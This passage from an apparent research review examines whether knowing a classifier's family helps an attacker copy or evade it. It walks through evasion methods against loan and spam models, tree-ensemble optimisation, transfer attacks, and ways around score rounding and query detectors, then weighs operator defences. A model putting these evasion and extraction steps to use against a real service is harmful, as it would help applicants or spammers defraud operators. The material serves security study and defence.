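Sanyal, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)*, studied such a system for image recognition. The customer states a minimum accuracy and a maximum response time, and the system picks at random among the models that meet both conditions. The attacker wants to copy the most accurate model within a given response time. With only that model behind the interface, the copy reached 87.13% fidelity and 92.00% accuracy. When the attacker queried the whole system without accounting for the other models, fidelity fell to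 79.84% and accuracy to 81.04%.

The attack worked better when the attacker identified the models first. Each answer came with the accuracy and response time of the model that produced it, so the attacker could map the available models by varying the requirements, then state requirements that only the desired model met. With 4,000 queries in total, this attack came within one percentage point of the single-model attack in both fidelity and accuracy. It beat the naive attack by up to 7.7 points in fidelity and 14.6 points in accuracy.

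This is the most direct measurement of how much identifying a model can help in extracting it, but the attacker identified each model's accuracy and speed, not its family. All the models were neural networks. In the comparison above, the copy was a ResNet and the target was a DenseNet, so the attacker did not even need to match the architecture. The gain came from ensuring that every answer in the training set came from the same model.

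A lender's service would probably not report such figures with each decision. An attacker who suspected a mixture of a tree and a logistic regression could instead look for signs of each, such as some scores recurring exactly across different applicants while others never do. Family inference would then help the attacker sort the answers by model before copying began, but none of these experiments tested that use.

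## How much does knowing the family help in evading the model?

Knowing the family helps less with evasion than with exact copying. An applicant who wants a loan they shouldn't get needs only one application close to their real one that the service approves, not a copy of the whole model. The family determines where such an application lies and how best to search for it. But an input made to fool one kind of model often fools other kinds too, and the applicant can check whether an attempt has worked with a single query.

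### The smallest change in each family

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x')\neq c(x),$$

where $x$ is the original input, $c(x)$ is its class and $d$ is the size of the change. The attacker can measure size as the number of features changed, the sum of the changes, the straight-line distance or the largest single change.

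For a linear model, the smallest straight-line change is the distance to a plane. Suppose the raw score (before the S-curve) is 2 and the weights are (3, 4). The distance is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}}=0.4,$$

and the attacker covers it by lowering the first feature by 0.24 and the second by 0.32. If the sum of the changes is what matters, it is better to leave the first feature alone and lower the second by 0.5, because 0.24 and 0.32 add up to 0.56.

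A decision tree's score is constant inside each box of inputs, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and an attacker can't use it to choose a direction. The smallest change that evades the tree moves the input into the nearest box of the other class, often by crossing a single threshold. If the lender refuses anyone with an income under 31,400 and a debt over 6,000, an applicant with an income of 31,000 and a debt of 9,000 needs only 400 more in income to avoid refusal.

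In a nearest-neighbour model with $K=1$, let $p$ be the stored borrower who currently decides the case and $q$ one with the other outcome. The distance from $x$ to the surface halfway between them is

$$\frac{\lVert x-q\rVert^2-\lVert x-p\rVert^2}{2\lVert p-q\rVert}.$$

The two borrowers in the earlier example have incomes and debts of (40, 10) and (50, 14) in thousands, and an applicant at (42, 10) is about 3.5 from the boundary. With more borrowers on record, the applicant may have to move farther, because they must end up closer to some borrower with the desired outcome than to every borrower without it.

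Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each feature separately, so the attacker can rank features by how much changing each one shifts the total. Suppose a spam filter gives an email log-odds of 3.0 in favour of spam, and adding four words would lower this by 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Adding all four brings the total to −0.3 and gets the email through. If all words are equally easy to add, the best strategy is to start with those that lower the log-odds most. In the Gaussian version, each feature's evidence follows a parabola, so a change that helps the attacker at first can backfire if it goes too far.

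Neural networks and radial SVMs have no such formula. An attacker who has the model takes small steps along its gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. For a ReLU network, the linear formula is exact until the input crosses into another linear region.

All these calculations require the model's weights, thresholds or stored records. Knowing the family therefore helps most when it also makes the model easy to copy. If the loan service returns exact scores from a logistic regression, the attacker can recover the weights with four queries and then use the formula to find the smallest change for every future applicant without querying again.

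### Evading a linear model with labels only

Lowd and Meek's 2005 paper shares its title with the 2017 review cited earlier. In it, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* asks how cheaply an attacker can evade a linear classifier that returns only labels. The attacker starts with one input from each class and has a price for changing each feature by one unit. For the loan service, the method works like this:

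1. Take a refused application and change its features one at a time to match an approved one. At some point the decision flips, and the feature that flipped it must have some weight.
2. Move that feature by repeated halving until the application sits almost exactly on the boundary.
3. Step away from the boundary by one unit of that feature, then measure how far each other feature must move to flip the decision. The distances give the relative weights.
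4. Choose the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and move it in the real application until the service approves.

Changing one feature is enough because the total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each feature. The attacker could get the same effect as changing any other feature at lower cost by changing the best one further. Lowd and Meek prove that the method comes within any chosen percentage of the lowest possible cost, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

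At 14 queries per search, as in the earlier examples, an attacker would need about 60 queries to the loan service for the first applicant and 14 for each later one. The surrogate method in *Cracking black-box models* uses 600 queries just to guess the family of such a service.

Yes/no features, such as whether a word appears in an email, are harder. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the answer is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method that works in all cases. An attacker can still get spam past the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes. They start from an email that gets through and make it more like the spam they want to send by undoing unnecessary changes and replacing two changes with one.

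Lowd and Meek tried this on a naive Bayes spam filter and a maximum entropy (logistic regression) spam filter, both trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could add or remove words from a fixed list, and each change counted equally.

| Filter | Words available | Words changed (median) | Cost relative to the minimum (median) | Queries (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
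| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |

These figures leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a word that flipped the decision, which made up 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. In the remaining runs, the attack's cost was at most 50% above the minimum.

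The attacker needed to know that the filters were linear, but not which learning algorithm had produced them. The algorithm still affected how many words the attacker needed, with the naive Bayes filter taking more than twice as many to evade as the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek attribute this to the maximum entropy filter having more large weights, so that a few well-chosen words had more effect on it.

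### Finding the smallest change in a tree ensemble

The problem is harder in theory for forests and boosted trees. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any input can get a positive total from a set of trees is NP-complete. In practice, they could usually solve the problem exactly by writing it as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which some variables may only be 0 or 1.

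Each threshold in the ensemble gets a variable that records which side of it the input is on, and each leaf gets one that records whether the input lands there. Constraints keep the threshold variables consistent, since an income below 30,000 is also below 50,000, and ensure that each tree has exactly one active leaf, the one those variables lead to. A further constraint requires the values of the active leaves to add up to a score for the opposite class. The solver then searches for the smallest change to the input that meets all the constraints. There are only finitely many sizes of change to check, because the smallest change that moves a feature into another interval between thresholds puts it just past the edge of that interval.

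*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) calls this the strongest attack for someone who has the model, and says it works for any cost that is linear in the program's variables. If the solver finds no solution, no evading input exists within the limits. The program applies only to models made of threshold checks, so an attacker must know the family to use it. But it also needs every threshold, so an outsider must first copy the ensemble.

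Kantchelian and colleagues also compared families, training seven models to tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. They chose 100 images that all seven classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would fool each model. The random forest and the boosted trees were among the most accurate, with error rates of 0.20% and 0.25%, but they were the easiest to fool under all four measures of the change's size. The radial SVM appeared to be the hardest.

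The gap in robustness is probably smaller than it looks. For trees and linear models, the solver found the smallest change or came close. The radial SVM and the neural network required approximate searches, mostly gradient-based, which may miss smaller changes. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the tree ensembles were fragile than that the SVM was robust.

Training can also change the ranking within a family. The researchers retrained the boosted trees while continually adding images with up to 28 of their 784 pixels altered to fool the model. The retrained model was harder to fool than the radial SVM when measured by the number of pixels changed, but easier to fool than the original boosted trees by the other three measures. An attacker who knows only that the target is a boosted tree model can't tell which version it is.

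A family that is hard to copy can also be easy to fool. The July 2026 preprint recommends random forests against copying because of their jagged boundaries, but Kantchelian and colleagues found that these boundaries lie close to nearly every input.

### Random noise and deliberate changes

Families also respond differently to random noise. In the 2022 experiment mentioned earlier, Fabra-Boluda and colleagues added noise to each numeric feature, with a standard deviation one fifth of the feature's own. They sorted the test inputs by difficulty, which they estimated from the answers of many other models.

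Noise hardly changed the predictions of partial least squares or of PART, which learns a list of rules. Naive Bayes's predictions changed more as the noise increased, largely regardless of how difficult the input was. The predictions of nearest neighbours, logistic regression and an SVM changed mainly on difficult inputs. JRip, another rule learner, did badly on some easy inputs, classifying only 256 of 479 easy images of a 6 as a 6 after noise was added. These patterns varied between the three datasets.

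*Unveiling the robustness of machine learning families* (Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues, 2024) developed this work into a full taxonomy of techniques by robustness and difficulty. Its disturbances imitate noise and variation in ordinary use, so the taxonomy can help an operator who expects faulty sensors or typing errors, but it is a poor guide to which model an attacker could fool most easily.

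The linear model shows why. If an input has $n$ features, all on the same scale, and noise moves each by a typical amount $s$, the input moves a total distance of about $s\sqrt n$. Only about $s$ of that is towards or away from the boundary, and half the time it is away. An attacker can move the input straight at the boundary and get the same effect with a change $\sqrt n$ times shorter. The factor is 8 for the 64-feature digit images in the 2022 study, 28 for images with 784 pixels, and only 1.7 for a loan application with three features.

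A model can also withstand noise because most inputs lie far from any boundary in most directions, even if a boundary is very close in one direction. PART's rules use threshold checks like those that made the tree ensembles so easy to fool, so its good result under noise is not evidence that it would resist an attack.

### When an input made for one model fools another

An attacker who can't see inside the target can alter an input to fool a surrogate model and hope that it also fools the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested this across families. They trained a neural network, a logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour model on handwritten digits, altered images to fool each one, and gave the altered images to the others. They also tested an ensemble in which the five models voted.

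| Target | Images made to fool | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Logistic regression | 91.43% |
| Decision tree | Logistic regression | 87.42% |
| Decision tree | Any of the five models | 47.20–89.29% |
| Five-model ensemble | Logistic regression | 44.14% |
| Neural network | Any of the five models | 0.82–38.27% |

No set of images fooled the decision tree more than 89.29% of the time. An attacker who knew nothing about the target and used a logistic regression as the surrogate would therefore have lost at most two percentage points to the best surrogate. The choice of surrogate mattered far more against the neural network.

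The changes to the images were large, which makes transfer look easier than it would be for a careful attacker. Most of the methods altered the images by 11.5% on average, and the attack on the logistic regression could shift a pixel by a quarter of its full range. The attack on the decision tree altered images by only about 1%, so its results can't fairly be compared with the rest.

Images altered to fool one model don't always work best against others from the same family either. Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each kind on separate parts of the data. Images altered to fool one logistic regression also fooled another more than 94% of the time, but the rate was lower between SVMs, between trees and between nearest-neighbour models.

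The same researchers then attacked digit classifiers that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services without knowing which method either service used. They started with 100 images, trained a surrogate on the returned labels, and used it to choose further queries. After 800 queries, images made on a logistic regression surrogate fooled Google's model 88.94% of the time. They tried two kinds of surrogate on Amazon's model, which turned out to be a logistic regression:

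| Queries to Amazon | Logistic regression surrogate | Neural network surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 96.19% | 87.44% |
| 2,000, with better-chosen queries | 95.83% | 95.68% |
| 6,400 | 96.43% | 96.78% |

The matching surrogate was nearly nine points ahead at 800 queries, but the lead was gone by 2,000. This suggests that knowing the family saves queries when the attacker can make only a limited number. But a logistic regression is also quicker to train than a network, whatever the target, and the same surrogate did well against Google's undisclosed method. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the early lead came from matching the target and how much from using a simpler model.

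### Why transfer works

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer through gradients. Let the loss be a number that rises as a model's answer gets more wrong. If the attacker moves an input a short distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest, the target's loss rises by about

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert\cos\theta,$$

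where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the target's loss and $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The attack transfers well if the target is sensitive to small changes and the two gradients point in similar directions.

For the linear model with weights (3, 4), the best possible change had length 0.4. If the attacker uses a surrogate with weights (4, 3), which points slightly the wrong way ($\cos\theta=0.96$), the change must have length 0.42. With a surrogate that uses only the first feature ($\cos\theta=0.6$), the length rises to 0.67. The surrogate's family does not directly affect this calculation, so a network whose gradient is close to (3, 4) would work better than a linear model with badly estimated weights.

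The third factor in Demontis and colleagues' account is how much the surrogate's loss depends on the particular examples it learned from. A complicated surrogate's loss has many small dips and peaks that another model's loss doesn't share, and an attacker who follows them ends up with an input that fools only the surrogate. They therefore recommend simple surrogates with a strong penalty on large weights.

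In a test on images of 8s and 9s, the attacker sent the target no queries and trained surrogates on separate images of the same kind. Within each learning method, the simpler surrogate transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the training images.

Forests have no useful gradient, so the formula doesn't apply to them, but slightly altered images made using most other models still fooled them. One tree tested whether a pixel's brightness was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack changed the result by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

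The forests resisted attack much better on Android malware. The attacker could only add features to an app, at most 30 out of 5,000, to avoid breaking the malicious code. A few added features affect only some of the trees, whereas the digit attack changed almost every pixel and so was likely to disturb them all. A family's vulnerability therefore depends on which changes the attacker can make. The malware result also gives little evidence of how well a forest would resist an attacker who knows the target is a forest, because none of these attacks aimed at its thresholds.

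Another explanation makes the family even less important. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), Ilyas and colleagues suggested that the weakness comes from the dataset rather than the way a model is trained. Different models would then learn the same fragile patterns and fail on the same inputs. This fits the high transfer rates between families on digits, but not the wide differences between targets.

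### Identifying the architecture first

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* tested whether identifying a model first makes evasion more successful. The targets were the 19 ImageNet networks whose architecture family the paper's metamodel had identified about 90% of the time. The attacker altered photographs to fool other networks, then tried the altered photographs on the target.

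| What the attacker knew | Networks used to make the images | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the family | Several families | 82.2% |
| The family predicted by the metamodel | Predicted family | 85.7% |
| The true family | True family | 86.2% |
| The exact network | The target itself | 100% |

Identifying the family first added 3.5 percentage points, and perfect identification would have added only another half point. The gain is modest, and its exact size is uncertain because it was measured on 100 photographs. The networks misclassified 28% to 38% of the photographs before any attack.

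The average hides large differences between targets:

| Target's family | No attack | Images made on the same family | Images made on a mix of all five | Images made on one other family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 38% | 64% | 70% | 50–64% |
| VGG | 32% | 96% | 93% | 49–85% |
| VGG with batch normalisation | 28% | 95% | 93% | 45–96% |
| ResNet | 30% | 87% | 75% | 39–76% |
| DenseNet | 29% | 90% | 80% | 35–77% |

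Nearly all the benefit came from ResNets and DenseNets. For SqueezeNet, the mix did better than the right family, perhaps because the collection had only two SqueezeNets and the attacker could use just one of them to make the images.

The last column shows the price of a wrong guess. Averaged over the five targets, the right family fooled 86.4% of images, the mix 82.2% and a wrong family about 61%. If wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other families, acting on the guess beats the mix only when

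$$86.4\,p+61\,(1-p)>82.2,$$

that is, when the probability $p$ of a correct guess is above about 83%. The metamodel cleared this bar. The best method for tabular classifiers, at 50.5%, would fall well short of it. If tabular families behaved like these networks, an attacker who trusted that method would fool the target about 74% of the time and would do better to attack a mix of surrogates.

It is unknown whether they do behave alike. All the targets here were neural networks trained on the same photographs, and the attacker had ready-made networks from every family. A tree and a logistic regression differ more than a ResNet and a DenseNet do, which could increase both the gain from a right guess and the loss from a wrong one.

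### What is left for family inference to save

Some attacks require neither knowing the family nor training a surrogate. An attacker who sees only labels can pick a direction, use binary search to find the distance to the decision boundary, and then adjust the direction to shorten that distance. This works even on trees, whose scores have no gradient to follow, because the distance to the boundary still varies with the direction. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* reports that a black-box attack by Cheng and colleagues succeeded against tree ensembles.

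This objection is strong, and probably decisive for an attacker who just wants one input to get through. The ProofPoint and Kaspersky attacks in MITRE's catalogue succeeded with surrogates and no recorded attempt to identify the family. Wrong assumptions also do less harm in evasion than in copying. If someone uses Lowd and Meek's method on a tree, the service's answer to the final application still shows whether it worked, and the only risk is that the change is larger than necessary.

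Knowing the family can still save queries, especially when the attacker has many inputs to disguise. Suppose the label-only search takes 20 adjustments, each adjustment requires measuring four distances, and each distance takes 14 queries. That comes to 1,120 queries per loan applicant, and the search has to be repeated for each new applicant. For a linear model, Lowd and Meek's method needs about 60 queries for the first applicant and 14 for each one after that. If that model returns exact scores, four queries are enough for all the applicants.

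Knowing the family can also make the change smaller, which matters when altering each feature takes effort or money or risks attracting attention. An attacker who knows the target is a tree ensemble and manages to copy it can compute the smallest change exactly, whereas a search may find a larger one. Some weaknesses are also specific to a family. For example, Gaussian naive Bayes can approve applicants with extremely low incomes when approved borrowers' incomes vary more than rejected borrowers' incomes. A search for the boundary nearest to an ordinary application would miss this.

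None of this work measures how large these savings are on real tabular services. Lowd and Meek's attacker knew that the filters were linear, and Kantchelian and colleagues had direct access to the trees. Papernot and colleagues compared surrogates but didn't try to identify the target first. No study compared an attacker who knew the learning family with one who didn't, given the same query budget, so the 3.5 points from ImageNet are still the closest thing to a measured benefit.

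## Can an operator hide the family, and is it worth doing?

An operator can defeat most of the signature tests fairly easily. The surrogate method is harder to stop because it needs only labels, and some attackers can learn the family without testing the model. Knowing the family often saves an attacker only a modest amount of work, so the operator has to decide how much it is worth inconveniencing honest customers to hide it.

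### Leaks that need no clever queries

Operators often reveal the family in their own documents. Patents, talks and error messages disclosed details of models in the cases described earlier. Documentation can also mislead an attacker. Amazon's described a model as "logistic regression", but the model drew a curved boundary.

Published plots are a less obvious leak. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) studied two kinds that researchers often publish for image networks. A t-SNE plot places inputs close together on a flat map if the network represents them similarly, and a loss plot shows the network's error during training. For each of three datasets, the team trained 2,250 networks of known type and taught an image classifier to recognise a network's type from its plot. They trained another 750 networks to test the classifier.

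Given a t-SNE plot, the attacker's classifier identified the correct architecture family (ResNet, MobileNet or DenseNet) for 81% to 86% of networks, and the exact type out of six for 74% to 77%. The paper's headline figure of 92.8% is for an attacker who already knows the other training settings. On photographs, the attack was more accurate with one plot than with 100 queries that returned only labels (67.4%), but less accurate than with 100 queries that returned scores (93.8%).

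The attack depends heavily on having training data that matches the target. A classifier trained on plots from networks trained on photographs was right for only 22.9% of networks trained on house numbers, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Adding plots from house-number networks, at 5% of the usual number, raised this to 60.3%.

An operator can alter a plot before publishing it, but leaving the plot out is safer. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the largest 60% of the values behind each point, the plot looked much the same, and their classifier's accuracy at identifying the network fell from 74.1% to 33.9%. But after they trained the classifier on altered plots too, it identified 83.4% of the networks from altered plots, more than it had from unaltered ones.

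All these networks classified images, so the percentages are weak evidence about a lender's model. Still, a loss plot would narrow the possible families for a tabular model, because it suggests a method that trains in rounds, such as a neural network or boosted trees, and rules out nearest neighbours.

Explanations can also narrow down the possible families. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) separates explanation methods that work with any model from those tied to certain types. Counterfactuals, LIME and SHAP work with any model; LIME and SHAP score how much each feature contributed to a decision. Other methods use gradients. According to *SoK*, computing gradients directly requires a differentiable model, which excludes trees and nearest neighbours, and some gradient-based methods usually require a neural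 network.

The values in an explanation can reveal more about the model than the type of explanation does. For a linear model, a single gradient gives all the weights. SHAP values can help test whether a model is additive, as logistic regression and naive Bayes are. If the service computes them from log-odds and treats the features as independent, a given income makes the same contribution in an additive model whatever the applicant's debt. An attacker can compare two applicants with the same income and different debts, and a difference in the contribution of income would show that the model isn't additive.

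Withdrawing the explanations only partly closes this leak, because attackers can estimate them from ordinary predictions. *SoK* includes an extraction attack that kept some of its advantage using such estimates.

Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018), in *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, found that an image network's running time grows in proportion to its number of layers. An attacker who can calibrate on the same type of processor can therefore estimate the network's depth from its response time.

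*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly estimates the width, depth and parameter count of language models. It uses the delay before a reply begins and the probability of each token in the reply, which is about all that many providers now return. On 32 open models, the average error for width was 23%. For models with more than three billion parameters, the average error for depth and parameter count was about 53%. The attack needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at a dollar per million.

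Both attacks assume the type of model is already known. Timing is less promising for telling apart the model families used on tabular data, because a small tree and a logistic regression both answer in microseconds, while the internet connection adds a delay thousands of times longer that varies between queries. A nearest-neighbour model that searches millions of records might be slow enough to stand out.

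Hiding such differences can slow a service down. In one privacy-preserving service for decision trees, the response time shows how deep in the tree an answer lies. According to *Enhanced Outsourced and Secure Inference for Tall Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), hiding the depth requires random delays of at least 0.5 to 1 second.

### Returning labels only

Without scores, an attacker can't run three of Sniffer's four tests or the mixed-difference test for naive Bayes. The surrogate method is affected much less, with its best accuracy falling from 50.5% to 40.7%.

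Removing scores does more to prevent copying. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, extracting a two-class logistic regression took an average of 41 queries with scores and at least 827 without them. An operator worried about extraction may therefore want to remove scores anyway, and hiding the family is a side benefit.

However, honest users lose useful information when they see only a label. Two refused applicants get the same label, but one with a score of 0.49 might succeed by paying off a small debt, while one with a score of 0.03 should probably look elsewhere. *Cracking black-box models* mentions weather forecasts, betting and sentiment analysis as other uses that need probabilities.

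### Rounding the scores

Rounding is a compromise that keeps most of this information. It works best against tests that depend on tiny changes in the score, such as Sniffer's test for trees.

Take a logistic regression with a weight of 1.5 on one feature. If the score is $p$, a small step $s$ in that feature changes it by about

$$1.5\,p(1-p)\,s.$$

At a score of 0.5, a step of 0.01 raises the score by $1.5\times0.25\times0.01\approx0.004$, to about 0.504, but a service that rounds to two decimals returns 0.50 both before and after the step. Sniffer uses a score that stays constant under small steps as a sign of a tree.

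Rounding doesn't hide every such step, since a score of 0.504 would rise to 0.508 and the service would return 0.51 instead of 0.50. The disguise works better for scores close to 0 or 1, where the curve is flatter:

| Score before the step | Change after a step of 0.01 | Steps that rounding hides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0038 | 62% |
| 0.90 | 0.0014 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 0.00015 | 99% |

If Sniffer made 20 comparisons, all near a score of 0.99, this logistic regression would pass as a tree about 74% of the time. It would almost certainly not pass if the scores were near 0.5.

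The linear test still works well when scores are rounded. The earlier example had weights of 1.5 and −2, and its first three scores round to 0.62, 0.88 and 0.18. Solving the equations with the rounded scores gives weights of 1.50 and −2.01 and predicts a score of 0.497 for the fourth query. The service returns 0.50, so an attacker who allows for rounding can still recognise the model as linear and has a good copy of it.

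An attacker who wants a more exact copy can search for the points where the rounded score changes. When it switches from 0.50 to 0.51, the true score is 0.505, so the log-odds are 0.02. For a model with three features, finding four such points by repeated halving takes about 56 queries, compared with four queries when the scores are exact. The attacker can also tell the logistic regression from a tree by the size of the jumps. As the feature increases, the regression's rounded score goes through 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 without skipping any, while a tree's score can jump from 0.31 to 0.62.

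Rounding does little to hide some families. A nearest-neighbour model with $K=5$ and equal votes returns multiples of 0.2, which stay the same after rounding to one decimal. Rounding to two decimals also has little effect on the surrogate method, because it moves each score by at most 0.005, much less than the 0.07 per class between the target's and surrogate's scores for one applicant in the earlier example.

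Few users would need the third decimal of a score for a loan decision. Rounding to two decimals does more harm when the important class is rare. A fraud detector might score one transaction 0.004 and another 0.0004. Investigators would want to look at the first one sooner, but both round to 0.00.

### Limiting and monitoring queries

Ma and colleagues found that commercial platforms set their own limits on queries per minute. These limits slow an attacker but don't reduce the total number of queries. At 60 queries a minute, the surrogate method would take ten minutes on the three-feature loan service.

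A limit on the total number of queries has more effect. *Cracking black-box models* reports clearly worse identification on ten datasets with 10 training queries per feature than with 100. But a total limit low enough to hinder identification, say 30 applications per customer, would shut out honest loan brokers. It would also still allow the eight-query linear test, and an attacker with 20 accounts could still send all 600 queries.

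The operator can instead look for suspicious query patterns. The surrogate method's uniform queries should be easy to spot because many of them fall in sparse regions, where they look least like real applications. The queries in these regions also give the attacker the most information.

Suppose 90% of real applicants have an income within a band that covers 40% of the permitted range, and the same is true of debt and credit history. If the features are independent, about 73% of real applicants fall inside all three bands, compared with $0.4^3=6.4\%$ of applicants drawn uniformly from the permitted ranges. Out of 20 applications, an honest broker would send about five with at least one value outside its band, and an attacker who samples uniformly would send about 19.

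Researchers have built detectors on related ideas, mainly to catch extraction. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier one, PRADA (2019), which measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier query by the same customer. It raises an alarm if these distances don't follow a normal distribution, so it misses attackers whose distances do. The detector proposed in *FDINET* compares how a neural network represents each query with how it represents typical training examples. On a dataset of traffic signs, it could raise an alarm after 50 queries with an average confidence of 96%.

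In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) later used an image generator to produce natural-looking queries that get past detectors of unusual inputs. As a defence, they proposed watching the order of the queries, because an attacker who keeps improving a query tends to move in a consistent direction. That would not catch the surrogate method, whose queries are independent of one another. Their defence also checks whether several models trained on different parts of the data agree about a query. This could work better, because those models are likely to disagree where training data is sparse.

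*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) groups queries to language models into windows of 1,500 and measures how far each window as a whole differs from normal traffic. It also adapts PRADA to the same task.

| Attack queries in the window | Alarms, new detector | Alarms, adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
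| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 77.8% |

If an attacker sent the surrogate method's 600 queries within one such window, those queries would make up 40% of it. A detector for loan applications that worked as well as this one would almost certainly catch the attack. The linear test's eight queries would make up only 0.5% of the window, and they can all be ordinary applications.

It isn't clear whether anyone has tested a detector on family inference itself. Neither *Cracking black-box models* nor Ma and colleagues report such a test, and the figures above come from extraction attacks on image and language models. The other signature tests would probably differ in how easy they are to detect. A simple range check stops the kernel test's huge values, and the tree test leaves pairs of nearly identical applications in the log.

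An attacker can avoid attention by inventing more realistic applicants, for instance from published income statistics, but classifiers from different families agree more often on such applicants, so each query reveals less. Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in extraction, where evading their detector made the copy worse. With scores and the right data, however, ordinary inputs can be enough. Zhang and colleagues reached their 93.8% using 100 randomly chosen test images as queries.

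Monitoring harms honest customers mainly through false alarms. An operator who checks 1,000 query windows from honest customers a day would get about three false alarms from the new detector and 73 from the adapted PRADA. Monitoring can also be unfair to people with unusual finances. A self-employed applicant with a high income and large debts may look invented, so the operator should judge a customer's whole pattern of queries rather than block single applications.

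### Combining models from different families

A lender could average the scores of a tree and a logistic regression. The averaged score would fail the tree test because it changes with every small step, and it would fail the linear test because the tree adds jumps. An attacker who plots the scores may still recognise the mixture from smooth slopes interrupted by jumps. The surrogate method would return some family from its list, but "ensemble" would be the only correct answer.

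Choosing at random which of the two models decides each application would spoil the attacker's data, as in the earlier example, but the same applicant might be refused in the morning and approved in the afternoon. That would be unfair, and it would reveal to the attacker that there is more than one model. Assigning each application permanently to one model avoids this contradiction, but two almost identical applicants can still get different decisions for no good reason.

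Either way, the lender has to maintain, check and explain two models instead of one. Combining them may not prevent evasion either. Images made to fool a logistic regression also fooled Papernot and colleagues' five-model ensemble 44% of the time. None of those attacks required the attacker to know what was in the ensemble.

### Secrecy or openness

Zhang and colleagues treat a model's architecture and settings as an asset that its owner must keep confidential. Ma and colleagues say that hiding the model's type is enough to hamper most attacks. On this view, even imperfect secrecy helps. If an attacker needs 600 queries to guess the family and still has an even chance of being wrong, some will choose an easier target.

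The opposing view goes back to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key should need to be secret, because the army can easily change it. By this standard, a learning family is a very poor key. With 11 equally likely families, it has about 3.5 bits of entropy, compared with 128 or more for a modern encryption key. If it leaks, the lender can change it only by building and checking a different kind of model.

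An attacker who doesn't know the family can also try every attack. This takes at most about six times the effort needed when the family is known, based on the earlier calculation extended to 11 families. That delay is useful, but an operator who needs real protection can't rely on it.

Identifying the family has little measured benefit for evasion, too. Zhang and colleagues used the plots to guess a network's type and training settings, then altered images to fool a similar substitute network. With the smallest changes they tried, 54.1% of these images also fooled the target, compared with 50.6% when they chose the substitute at random. The difference is well within the variation between their runs. Hiding the family can matter more against exact copying, but not against equation solving, which also identifies linear models.

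Some people have good reasons to know the family. *Cracking black-box models* calls this knowledge a key measure of transparency, which might help satisfy regulators. Allana and colleagues write that explanations help people understand decisions that go against them and help compliance officers check whether a model follows the rules. They add that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has made the need for explanations more urgent.

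These are mainly arguments for explaining decisions, and the name of the family is only a small part of an explanation. A refused applicant learns little from hearing that the lender uses a random forest. A counterfactual such as "Approved if your debt were 2,000 lower" is far more useful to the applicant, and also to an attacker, who can use such explanations to copy a forest. A lender who publishes counterfactuals but keeps the family secret is protecting the less valuable information.

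Regulators and auditors have more use for the family's name, but the lender can tell them in confidence. Journalists and independent researchers still have to rely on what the lender publishes or infer the family themselves.

For most operators, it makes sense to take precautions that barely affect honest users, such as generic error messages and range checks on inputs. Hiding the family isn't a good enough reason to remove scores or restrict customers' queries. Preventing extraction may be, particularly if the model is linear and an attacker could recover all of it from a few dozen exact scores.
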